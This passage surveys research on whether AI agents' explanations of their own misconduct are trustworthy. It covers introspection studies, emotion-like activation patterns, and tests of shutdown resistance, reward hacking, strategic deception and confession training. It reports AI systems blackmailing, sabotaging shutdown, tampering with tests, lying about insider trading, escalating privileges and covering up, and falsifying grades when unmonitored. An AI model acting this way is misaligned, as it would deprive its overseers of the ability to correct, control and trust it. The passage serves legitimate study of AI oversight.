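The researchers then asked the models, in new sessions, how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models didn't state a choice in these sessions, so they couldn't infer the weights from one. The correlation between the reported weights and those that guided the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. It was close to zero for the original models, which had never seen the examples. GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its weights (0.54 squared), so its report of any one weight could still be quite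 wrong.

When Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. The models also became better at reporting preferences the researchers hadn't given them. The researchers do not claim the models were introspecting, since learning the preferences may also have taught the models to report them. The models were also speaking for fictional characters, which may be easier or harder than describing themselves.

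Models are less reliable when they describe the rules they follow. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B how it handled requests that encourage discrimination. It said it wouldn't respond to requests invoking stereotypes, but it agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. After the researchers trained the model to state rules that matched its behaviour, a separate auditor model that used those rules to predict refusals improved its score from 36% to 92%. Before this training, the model had apparently learned what a responsible assistant would say about itself without learning whether it was true. The same may apply to an agent that says "I never delete files without permission".

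### Whether a model knows itself better than a similar model would

Models that can describe their habits may be using information that only they have. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Looking Inward* to have found such privileged access. They trained one model to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as whether it would continue a number sequence with an odd or an even number, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. When Llama 70B was the first model and GPT-4o the second, Llama predicted its own answers to new questions 17 points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. Models also remained good at predicting their own behaviour after the researchers changed it with further training.

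The ability had limits. Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. The models also struggled to predict features of longer outputs, such as stories.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offered another explanation for results like these. Every model resembles itself more than any other model, so it could predict itself best without introspecting. To test this, they needed nearly identical models, so the 21 open models they studied included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

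The researchers measured which of two sentences each model gave a higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. If a model could introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. Instead, a model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely the more alike the two were, and it had no extra advantage in matching its own. A similar test with predicted words gave the same result.

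Song and colleagues' finding weakens the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, which come from different companies and may differ in many ways. The same objection applies to the small advantage of a model's own explanations in the positive case, where the other models always came from different families. The finding doesn't directly refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues studied grammar and word prediction and didn't train their models to predict themselves.

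Later results are mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on facts about themselves and about each other, and found that each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Another team had found that the same two models predicted themselves better than they predicted each other on a narrower task, so any privileged access may be fragile. Lindsey thinks that models do predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned concepts, but he doesn't think this shows awareness of how they process information. His "bread" experiment gives better evidence that a model can use its earlier state.

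An owner who wants to predict what an agent will do next can largely ignore the dispute over whether its statements about its habits come from introspection or training, because true statements are useful either way. If a closely related model is similar enough to describe those habits accurately, the owner can also ask that model.

### What an owner can learn after an incident

An agent might say, "I tend to act before checking. That is why I deleted the folder." The first sentence is a claim about how the agent generally behaves, and the second is about one act. Betley's and Plunkett's experiments suggest that the first could be accurate even if the agent has no access to what caused the deletion.

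The second sentence could still be invented. Perhaps the agent does tend to act before checking, and skips its checks before 60% of deletions. But the transcript might show that this time it listed the folder's contents and misread the list. The agent would then have explained the deletion by a real tendency that played no part in it.

If an agent deletes files and then says that it tends to act before checking, its owner can ask about that habit in a new session with the same standing instructions but no record of the incident. The agent then can't infer its answer from the deletion and has no angry owner to placate. If it still reports the habit, the owner can test the claim on disposable copies of the files. Before each test, one colleague predicts what the agent will do using only the transcript of the incident, and another uses both the transcript and the agent's statement. If the second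 colleague's predictions are consistently better, the statement provides some information about how the agent tends to act.

The owner could also skip the predictions and count how often the agent checks. Karvonen and colleagues note that the same is true of their own experiments, since anyone who can rerun the model can see what it does. Explanations would be most valuable where nobody can run a clean test, for example to find out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected an evaluation, but nobody can check their accuracy there either. The owner may not need the agent to suggest possible causes either. When the researchers described four puzzling behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, a model's first three guesses included the cause reported by an earlier study at least 60% of the time.

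Most of these experiments used short questions with short answers, while an agent may run hundreds of commands before it deletes anything. Karvonen and colleagues came closest to studying agents. About 9% of their main set of prompts included tools or standing instructions, and they also used simulated audits in which another model led the target through a scenario with invented tools. In one case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the researchers traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". But they still examined only one short reply at a time.

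Longer runs may widen the gap between what a model says and what it does. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that can state that the players in a coordination game should take turns, but then fail to take turns when they play it. An agent might likewise say in a new session that it always checks a folder first, and do so in a brief test, but stop checking two hours into a cleanup. The owner's test should therefore last about as long as the job that went wrong.

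## Testing "I panicked" and "I misunderstood the instruction"

If an agent damaged someone's data because it panicked, then a state resembling distress in the model helped cause the act, and weakening that state should make such acts rarer. If the agent misunderstood its instruction, a clearer instruction should make them rarer.

### What a "desperate" pattern does inside Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a search for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. Each emotion had a characteristic pattern, which the researchers could look for elsewhere. They could also strengthen a pattern artificially, much as Lindsey planted the pattern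 for "bread".

To check that the patterns respond to more than emotional words, the researchers wrote a message from a user who had taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and wanted advice. They changed only the dose. As they raised it to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker.

The patterns mostly track whichever emotion is most relevant to what the model is writing or about to write, so they don't continuously record the model's own mood. The emotion may be someone else's. If an owner sends frantic messages and the "desperate" pattern rises, the pattern may represent the owner's desperation.

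The researchers then tested an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 as the email assistant of a fictional company. The model read in the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The "desperate" pattern rose while the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. It rose again while the model wrote its response, and spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. The pattern returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

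That timing doesn't prove that the pattern contributed to the blackmail, because the deadline could have produced both. So the researchers altered the pattern directly. Across a set of similar scenarios, the model normally blackmailed someone in 22% of runs, though the released version rarely does. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Other emotions had less predictable effects. A moderate increase in "anger" led to more blackmail, but with a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail.

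The results were similar for programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" pattern was weak during the model's first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. The model then found a shortcut that worked only because the test lists shared a mathematical property, and the pattern subsided once the tests passed. Across similar tasks, strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating, and strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced it.

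The model's writing did not always show which state it was in. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some runs the reasoning read as composed and methodical. An investigator therefore can't rule out that something like panic contributed just because a transcript shows no agitation. The experiments also don't show how much the pattern contributes when nobody interferes, because an artificial boost may be larger than any natural change.

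### The state before a destructive command

Deleting a database is not very similar to blackmail or cheating, and the evidence on destructive commands, though thinner, suggests the opposite effect. BestHub's *Inside Claude Mythos*, a secondhand summary of Anthropic's tests on a later model, reports that strengthening patterns for feeling peaceful or relaxed increased destructive tool use by 4.5% and slightly reduced deliberation. Strengthening patterns for frustration and paranoia reduced destructive actions by 5% and increased deliberation. In sessions with the unaltered model, the positive patterns rose during the five steps before a destructive command and the negative ones fell.

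If the summary is right, "I panicked" has the effect backwards for this model, because something closer to distress made it more likely to stop and think. "Carelessness", which Claude blamed for the loss of William Baude's lecture notes, would be a better description.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. They come from different models, and the cheating followed repeated failures, whereas an agent can delete a folder while a job is going smoothly. The patterns may also represent situations that people describe in emotional words, so "desperate" could mean something like having no legitimate options left. Either way, someone investigating a deletion can't assume that desperation makes deletions more likely just because it makes cheating more likely.

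BestHub also describes a pattern for "unsafe and risky code". Strengthening it moderately made the model refuse its task, while weakening it let the model keep searching for credentials, as the PocketOS agent did before the deletion. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, published with the model in June 2026, that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internals indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

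That makes "I didn't realise this was against the rules" hard to believe for those actions. But an agent can know it is breaking a rule without foreseeing the damage, as may have happened at PocketOS.

### Distress ratings that change with a tool's description

An owner who can't measure a model's activations has to rely on the model's reports about its own state. Szeider (2026) tested such reports in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* by having GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 try to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. With every action, the model had to describe its state in a few words and rate its distress from 1 to 7.

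The models could also use a tool that did nothing except return a message that the system was back to baseline. Its description advised using it to relieve "elevated processing strain". After using it, the models lowered their distress ratings by 1.17 points on average. In one run, Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" (a rating of 5) to "cautiously optimistic" (3), although it was no closer to finishing. None of the 200 runs in the study succeeded.

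Models might have used the "relief" tool when their ratings were unusually high and about to fall anyway. To check this, Szeider gave them a different tool in other runs. They could also use this one whenever they liked, but it only reported that the system was working normally. Opus 4.5's ratings didn't change after it used this tool, but fell by 1.48 points after it used the "relief" tool. The difference was smaller for the other models, and could have been chance for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were low to begin with.

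The soothing description alone was enough to lower the ratings, which still fell by 1.29 points when Szeider made the tool's response neutral. Gemini and Grok still showed the effect when told to ignore such language and rate only their progress. Opus 4.5, given the same instruction, never used the tool.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The models' internal states may have stayed the same while their reports changed to fit the description. Or the description may have changed the states, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, and the models reported the change accurately. The ratings alone can't show which is right, but a company could check whether its model's "calm" pattern rises after the model uses the tool.

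With the neutral tool, all four models gave higher ratings late in the session than at the start, as they would if the ratings reflected mounting failure, so the reports weren't entirely arbitrary. But a single sentence in a tool's description could shift them by more than a point, and an owner's furious question after a deletion probably suggests an emotional state much more strongly. The Replit agent's claim that it "panicked instead of thinking" could have been shaped by such a question. It also came after the event, whereas Szeider's models gave their ratings as they worked. So a distress-like state can help cause misconduct even though a model's report of distress is poor evidence that it did.

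Researchers could test how well "I panicked" indicates the state it describes. They could strengthen the "desperate" pattern in half of a set of runs, leave the rest alone, and later ask each model that cheated why it did so. The explanation would be evidence of that state only if models gave it more often in the altered runs.

### Whether clearer instructions stop models resisting shutdown

In 2025 two research groups tried clarifying the instructions of models that had interfered with attempts to shut them down, and reached different conclusions.

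*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. A model was solving simple maths problems on a computer when it learned that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs after the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down".

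Critics replied that the researchers had given the models conflicting orders, since a model can't finish its maths problems once it has been shut down. The Palisade team then told the models to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished. Another OpenAI model, codex-mini, still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs.

The team also asked the models to explain their actions. Many admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to complete the task. Some copied out their instructions correctly and then reported doing the opposite, so they had not missed the instruction. Others claimed they had followed orders to override the shutdown, but they had received no such orders.

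OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions from an application's developer above those from its user. When the shutdown instruction was in the user's message, models often said that they had ignored it in favour of the developer's instructions. If that was the reason, putting the shutdown instruction in the developer's message should have reduced the sabotage. Sabotage increased instead, and the team concluded that the explanation was probably made up afterwards.

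Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied to Palisade in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), running a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model requested problems one at a time until a message warned that the next request would shut down the machine. They counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately. With no instruction about shutdown, it complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. Not all of the other runs should be counted as sabotage, because they included behavior such as submitting answers early or reading the shutdown script.

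When the researchers told Gemini in advance to comply with any shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining runs, Gemini mentioned in its recorded reasoning the need to finish the task or save its progress. When they then stated that allowing the shutdown took precedence over every other instruction, compliance reached 100%. It remained at 100% when they told Gemini that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown under these instructions, in tests of 500 runs.

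Finally, Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the conflict by moving the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, even under the original instructions. A model that valued its own survival would have had as much reason to resist as before, so this suggests that the models had resisted in order to finish the maths. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, they would still have intended to block the shutdown, as a means to that goal. They may have misunderstood whether their user cared more about finishing the maths or allowing the shutdown.

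The result is harder to interpret because clarifying an instruction can also make it more forceful. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the models may have reasoned that staying on would help them finish, but given more weight to an explicit order to allow shutdown. Such a model would respond to a clearer instruction just as a confused model would. One person who replied accepted that models resist shutdown to complete a particular task, but saw no need to assume a more general drive for self-preservation.

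Later results haven't fully settled the matter. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week project, reran Palisade's test on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none with prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's. Zero in 100 doesn't rule out a low rate of resistance. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

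Palisade later tested a wider set of models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, and told them that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, this reduced resistance but often didn't eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had also found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own, so the exact wording matters.

A commenter on Schlatter and colleagues' post suspected that the models were behaving as they had in training, where they earned points for completing tasks. He told them that after a shutdown notice they would get points only for allowing the shutdown. This almost eliminated resistance to shutdown in the three OpenAI models, which each resisted at most once in 100 runs, though he had developed the prompt using two of them. His results suggest that a model can fully understand an instruction and still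 act on a conflicting habit from training.

### What o3 said about its own cheating

A clearer instruction made almost no difference in another set of tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases in which models got high scores by tampering with a test instead of solving the problem. In one case, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's code found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a step the software needed to measure the code's speed.

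After one such plan, the researchers asked o3 ten times whether its approach followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks where it had cheated, o3 reliably replied that its actions were what the user wanted, so it didn't always respond to the question as an accusation, even though it may sound like one.

The ten answers are evidence against a misunderstanding because they show that o3 could tell its plan was not what the user wanted. In one task, the researchers also added instructions not to cheat, but these had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When they presented the task as helping scientists with research that would have real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

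The answers don't show why o3 cheated, because a model that cheats out of habit could give the same answer as one that set out to deceive its user. o3 may have compared its plan with the user's wishes only when asked. METR also suggests that models may see some tasks as games in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge, and the tests resembled the training in which models learn to get high scores.

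Misunderstanding and bad intent can also occur together. In one programming contest, a model often wrote code to read the answers, wrongly believing that the software contained them. "I was mistaken about the files" would have been true but would have left out that the model was looking for the answers.

A model's behaviour when it thinks nobody is watching can provide better evidence against a misunderstanding. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on experiments led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, in which models evaluated other models. In some cases, a model appeared to grade accurately when it thought people were monitoring it, but falsified scores to protect the other model when it thought they weren't. If it had misread its grading instructions, it should have made the same errors either way.

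### Rerunning the incident with one change

To test an excuse, an investigator can rebuild the situation just before the harmful act, change only the factor that the excuse names, and run both versions many times. If the excuse is right, the harm should be rarer without that factor:

effect = rate of harm with the factor − rate of harm without it

Suppose an agent deletes a live folder and says it thought the files were temporary. Its owner makes 200 disposable copies of the project as it was just before the deletion, and adds a note to half of them saying that the folder holds live data. In this invented example, the agent deletes the folder in 30 of the 100 unchanged copies and in 6 of the 100 with the note. The note lowers the deletion rate by 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. If the note didn't cause any deletions itself, about four-fifths of the deletions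 in the unchanged copies depended on the missing information. The excuse doesn't explain the other fifth, and it may not explain the original incident, which could have been one of those. With only ten copies of each version, the result might have been three deletions against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The note should state a fact, such as "This folder holds live data", to test whether the agent was missing information. An order such as "Never delete this folder" might also stop an agent that knew what the folder held but didn't care. The same problem made the shutdown tests hard to interpret.

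The owner also has to avoid changing anything else. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ranked their instructions, but they also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes tried to comply with a shutdown by doing nothing. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore had at least two possible causes. Giving a third set of copies an irrelevant note would show whether any added text makes the agent more careful, much as Szeider's neutral tool showed how using any tool affected the ratings.

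Panic is harder to isolate. An owner who suspects that repeated errors led to a deletion would do better to keep the errors and remove the pressure around them, such as a countdown or angry messages, because without the errors the agent would have nothing to repair. The company that trained the model can leave the text unchanged and weaken the "desperate" pattern directly.

Investigators can test other excuses in the same way. On another of its tasks, METR couldn't tell whether models used forbidden commands as a strategy or because they had forgotten the rule. Repeating the rule just before the relevant step would help distinguish these explanations. Even a reason that appears in a model's recorded reasoning can turn out to have little effect on its actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites an experiment in which sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how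 often a model blackmailed someone.

An explanation from another AI system needs the same check. In a project described on Anthropic's alignment science blog, researchers thought many of a language model's explanations of puzzling behaviour were probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they relied only on the measured effects of editing the prompts.

Reruns can mislead if the model recognises them as a test. In 89% of the runs where Gemini had been told in advance to comply with the shutdown but didn't, its reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. An agent may behave differently if it thinks it is solving a puzzle rather than working for a customer. A copy of the real project, with its original instructions and ordinary clutter, is less likely to look like a puzzle than an invented scenario is.

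## False denials and trained confessions

An agent can give a false explanation without meaning to mislead anyone, or it can do so knowing the true one. Recent system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, include tests for knowingly false explanations, and some researchers have tried to prevent them by training models to admit what they did. This work is relevant to intent because an agent that hides what it did may have known that someone would object.

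### Telling a lie from a confabulation

A lying agent, unlike a confabulating one, contradicts what it represents as true. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) says the Replit agent deleted a database and then lied about the deletion. But the agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked, and its false claim about the rollback may have been an honest error.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting sabotage, looks only for a "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes to be false, and sets aside whether the model intended to deceive. Because a model's beliefs are hard to establish, the researchers rely on easier cases, such as well-known facts or facts that the model must have learned in order to do well in training. In a real incident, the nearest equivalent is a fact plainly recorded in the transcript. If an agent says it never touched a folder but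 the transcript shows that it erased the folder, the correct answer was available to it when it made the denial.

Even then, the agent might have made a mistake. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes confabulation, which fills a gap in a model's knowledge, from "semantic illusion", in which the model has the relevant information but still gets the answer wrong, perhaps because it built on an earlier error. An agent that wrote "backup complete" after a failed backup might repeat the claim an hour later, even though the error message is still in its context window.

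One way to separate lies from errors is to vary the model's reasons for lying. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers compare a model's ordinary answers with those it gives when it has such a reason, such as playing a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost. They define the two rates as:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth given a reason to lie)

The second rate includes errors the model would have made anyway, so the difference between the two rates is a better guide to how many falsehoods the reason produced.

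An investigator could adapt this by making copies of a session after a deletion. A technician would question half of the copies to find out which files to recover, and a manager would question the rest to decide whether to withdraw the agent. Both would need to ask the same neutral question, because models often change their answers when a questioner disapproves. Suppose 5% of the copies deny the deletion to the technician and 45% deny it to the manager. All the copies have the same record, so ignorance can't explain the difference.

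The clearest evidence of a lie is recorded reasoning in which the agent states the truth and plans to say something else.

### A trading agent that hid its tip

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found reasoning of this kind in 2023. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader at an invented firm. The firm was struggling, and GPT-4's manager wanted better results. GPT-4 then received an insider tip about a merger. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but in most runs it bought the shares anyway.

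GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning space that it should keep the tip secret and attribute the trade to something else, such as market trends. It then did so in its report to the manager. When the manager asked whether it had known about the merger beforehand, GPT-4 usually said it had not. It had written down the real reason before giving a false one, so this wasn't confabulation.

In December 2024, Apollo published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, in which Alexander Meinke and colleagues questioned models that had secretly acted against their developers' wishes, for instance by disabling an oversight mechanism. OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. At the time, OpenAI's software discarded o1's hidden reasoning after each turn, so o1 could see what it had done but not what it had been thinking. When o1 denied an action, it was therefore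 contradicting a transcript it could see, but when it denied a motive, it may have been guessing.

### How often current models conceal what they did

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test that Apollo ran on Astra, in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs with prompts explaining the harm inaccurate data would cause. When questioned afterward, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

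Apollo doesn't treat these low rates as substantial evidence about how well Astra behaves. It had only three days to test the model, and at Astra's highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of the samples contained reasoning about being evaluated. Such reasoning may lead a model to behave better than it would in actual use.

OpenAI also ran its own tests, leaving out the instructions its products normally include to discourage deception. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it had not run. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. These tests count false reports without separating lies from errors. A model that falsely claims to have run a check may be hiding that it skipped it, or may just be writing the usual ending of a coding report.

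Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview reports that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal it. The company found no clear cases in the final version. But the percentage for earlier versions covers all interactions, and in most of them the model presumably had nothing to hide. Someone investigating a deletion would need to know the rate of concealment among cases where a model has done something wrong, which could be far higher.

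*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that an agent could complete fully only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that needed two signatures but had only one. The researchers identified violations from the software's logs rather than from the agents' own accounts. The agents' final reports often left the violations out. Omitting a violation is weaker evidence of lying than denying it when asked, since the agent may have thought it unimportant.

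An agent can also mislead its owner while admitting the act. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) questions agents about a hidden wrongdoing and scores two kinds of deception separately. Fabrication means making a materially false statement, such as denying the act. Misdirection means presenting innocent causes as the main explanation, even if the agent admits the act. For example, an agent that wiped a disk might write three paragraphs about an unstable server and mention its own command in the last line.

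### What a cover-up shows about intent

An agent that believes it has deleted rubbish has no obvious reason to hide the deletion. Concealment therefore suggests that the agent represented the act as something people would disapprove of. But it may have come to represent the act that way only after seeing the result.

Anthropic examined a case in which it had told an earlier version of Mythos Preview not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. Instead of disclosing this, it submitted the leaked figure and widened the confidence interval, the range in which it claimed the true value lay, so that its answer would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

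The researchers also looked at the model's activations and found no concerning patterns at the point where it wrote the search, which suggests it wasn't looking for the answer. Patterns associated with cheating became strong only after the answer appeared. The breach was probably an accident, but the cover-up was deliberate. An investigator who knew only about the cover-up might have concluded that the model had gone looking for the answer.

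The model also reasoned that it had seen the answer unintentionally, which seems to have been true. But patterns associated with rationalising theft and "just following orders" were active during this reasoning, which the researchers took as a sign that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. Finding the answer by accident didn't justify using it. "It was an accident" can be true of one step and misleading about the next, so an investigator should ask about each step separately.

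In another case, the model needed to edit files that it lacked permission to change. It found a way to insert code that would run with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and described the approach as "sneaky". Patterns associated with backdoors and malware were active while it was still planning. It designed the code to disable itself after running, and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. When it ran the cleanup, patterns associated with strategic manipulation appeared. This time the model seems to have represented the act as wrong before carrying it out.

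The names of these patterns are the researchers' interpretations, and Anthropic examined only two cover-ups in this way. An owner usually can't see activations, but may be able to find out what the agent had read and written before it acted. In Lee and colleagues' study, agents told to keep working until they finished broke rules found in internal documents 1,016 times. In 98.3% of these cases, the rule had appeared in the agent's session before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting, so it couldn't truthfully claim that it learned of the rule only afterwards.

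An agent can knowingly break a rule without wanting the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. Across all the models, the rate at which agents violated rules in documents rose from 32.2% to 43.6% under the instructions to keep working. When the researchers sampled violations that occurred only under those instructions, the user's goal was the most common reason for overriding the rule, cited in 83% of cases. The agents seem to have broken rules mainly to finish their work, so they were more likely to have knowingly accepted any resulting harm than to have sought it.

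Some models may also deny failures of every kind. If training has rewarded a model for appearing successful, it might deny an accidental deletion as readily as a deliberate one. A denial would then be almost useless as evidence of intent, because its likelihood ratio would be near 1.

Recorded reasoning could settle some of these cases, but newer models may provide less of it. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was often shorter than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. In coding tasks that were impossible within the rules, Astra often described its workaround as normal code organisation, whereas Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate concealment. It lists "confessions" among methods that might help people monitor models if their reasoning becomes less informative.

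### Rewarding a model for confessing

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs, can teach it to hide its failures. A model that skips a required test but convinces the grader it ran the test gets the same score as one that ran it. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove this incentive by scoring the model's answer and its account of the answer separately.

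After the model answers, the researchers ask it for a confession, a report on how far it complied with its instructions and policies. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for admitting it.

The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations meant to provoke misbehaviour, including cheating on tests and pursuing hidden aims. On average across these tests, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it concealed was higher, because it didn't misbehave in every case. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. The model also made some false admissions. It had often confessed honestly even before the training, which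 improved its honesty only modestly.

In many of the missed cases, the model seemed not to realise it had done anything wrong. Rewarding honesty can't correct a false account the model believes. Suppose the PocketOS agent really had thought its deletion would affect only staging. If Crane had asked for a confession before either of them knew about the loss, the agent could have honestly reported no damage to live data.

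The method also assumes that admitting misbehaviour is easier for a model than inventing a cover story that fools the grader. The researchers found some support for this, especially for serious misbehaviour. But if a model learned to write confessions that only looked honest to the grader, the separate reward would reinforce those too.

### Learning to admit mistakes from school questions

Li and colleagues found that models can learn to confess from much simpler examples. They wrote 385 high-school-level questions and paired each with one correct and one incorrect answer, giving 770 short conversations. In each, the assistant gives one of the answers, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the follow-up replies, so it learned to make some mistakes and then admit them.

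The researchers then gave the model longer tasks, each with a second objective and orders to keep it secret. In one, it had to organise a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The tasks lasted 20 to 150 turns and were unrelated to the school questions. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it, but the trained version almost always admitted it. In control runs with no hidden objective, the trained model falsely claimed to have one at most 1% of the time.

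The researchers also broke each objective into three details and counted how many the model revealed. The trained model revealed an average of 28% to 100% of them, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, giving the trained model an innocent cover story didn't reduce how many true details it revealed.

Starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking for details worked better than starting with "What is your secret objective?", which led to more denials and refusals. Before any training, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details, while GPT-4.1 revealed none. When the researchers began Claude's reply with words such as "My secret objective is", it revealed all the details. But if they had also given it a cover story, it mentioned the cover story in at least 97% of trials, often adding invented details.

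After the training, the model carried out its hidden objectives and evaded an automatic monitor about as often as before. When a user's request conflicted with its standing instructions, it followed the standing instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of its confessions may therefore reflect a weaker tendency to obey the order to keep quiet. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, but they recommend tests in which confessing doesn't require disobedience.

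They also tested whether the model had to learn to produce the mistakes it admitted. When they supplied the wrong answers themselves and trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives. Nguyen and colleagues' training on the intention question also had narrow effects.

In another version, the researchers used difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong. When they trained it to judge its answers against the correct ones, its honesty about hidden objectives mostly disappeared. When they instead trained it to say what it believed, even if that meant calling a wrong answer true, much of the honesty returned. The training seems to work by bringing the model's reports closer to its beliefs. That should make the model lie less, but it would still confabulate if it was wrong about its own reasons.

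In *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (2026), Bruce Lee, Yueh-Han Chen and Tomek Korbak trained GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 agents to use a special reporting tool while they were behaving deceptively. The training reduced undetected harmful actions, and the agents also used the tool when they pursued misaligned goals without being told to misbehave. A report made during the act can't be an attempt to calm an angry owner, but it shows only that the agent classed its behaviour as deceptive, not why it behaved that way.

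### Admitting a violation without knowing the motive

All three methods mainly test whether a model admits that it broke a rule or concealed something. Li and colleagues also asked the model what its hidden objective was, but they had written that objective into its instructions, which it could still read. The model usually admitted to the objective, whether or not it had achieved it. When an agent deletes a database on its own initiative, its instructions don't contain an objective that explains the deletion.

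The researchers also asked the trained model about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. Although the trained model hadn't performed these actions, it detected the hidden objectives almost as well. It recovered fewer details, however, and was more vulnerable to cover stories. A confession can therefore come largely from reading the transcript. Li and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to objectives that a model acquires in training, which it may be unable to put into words.

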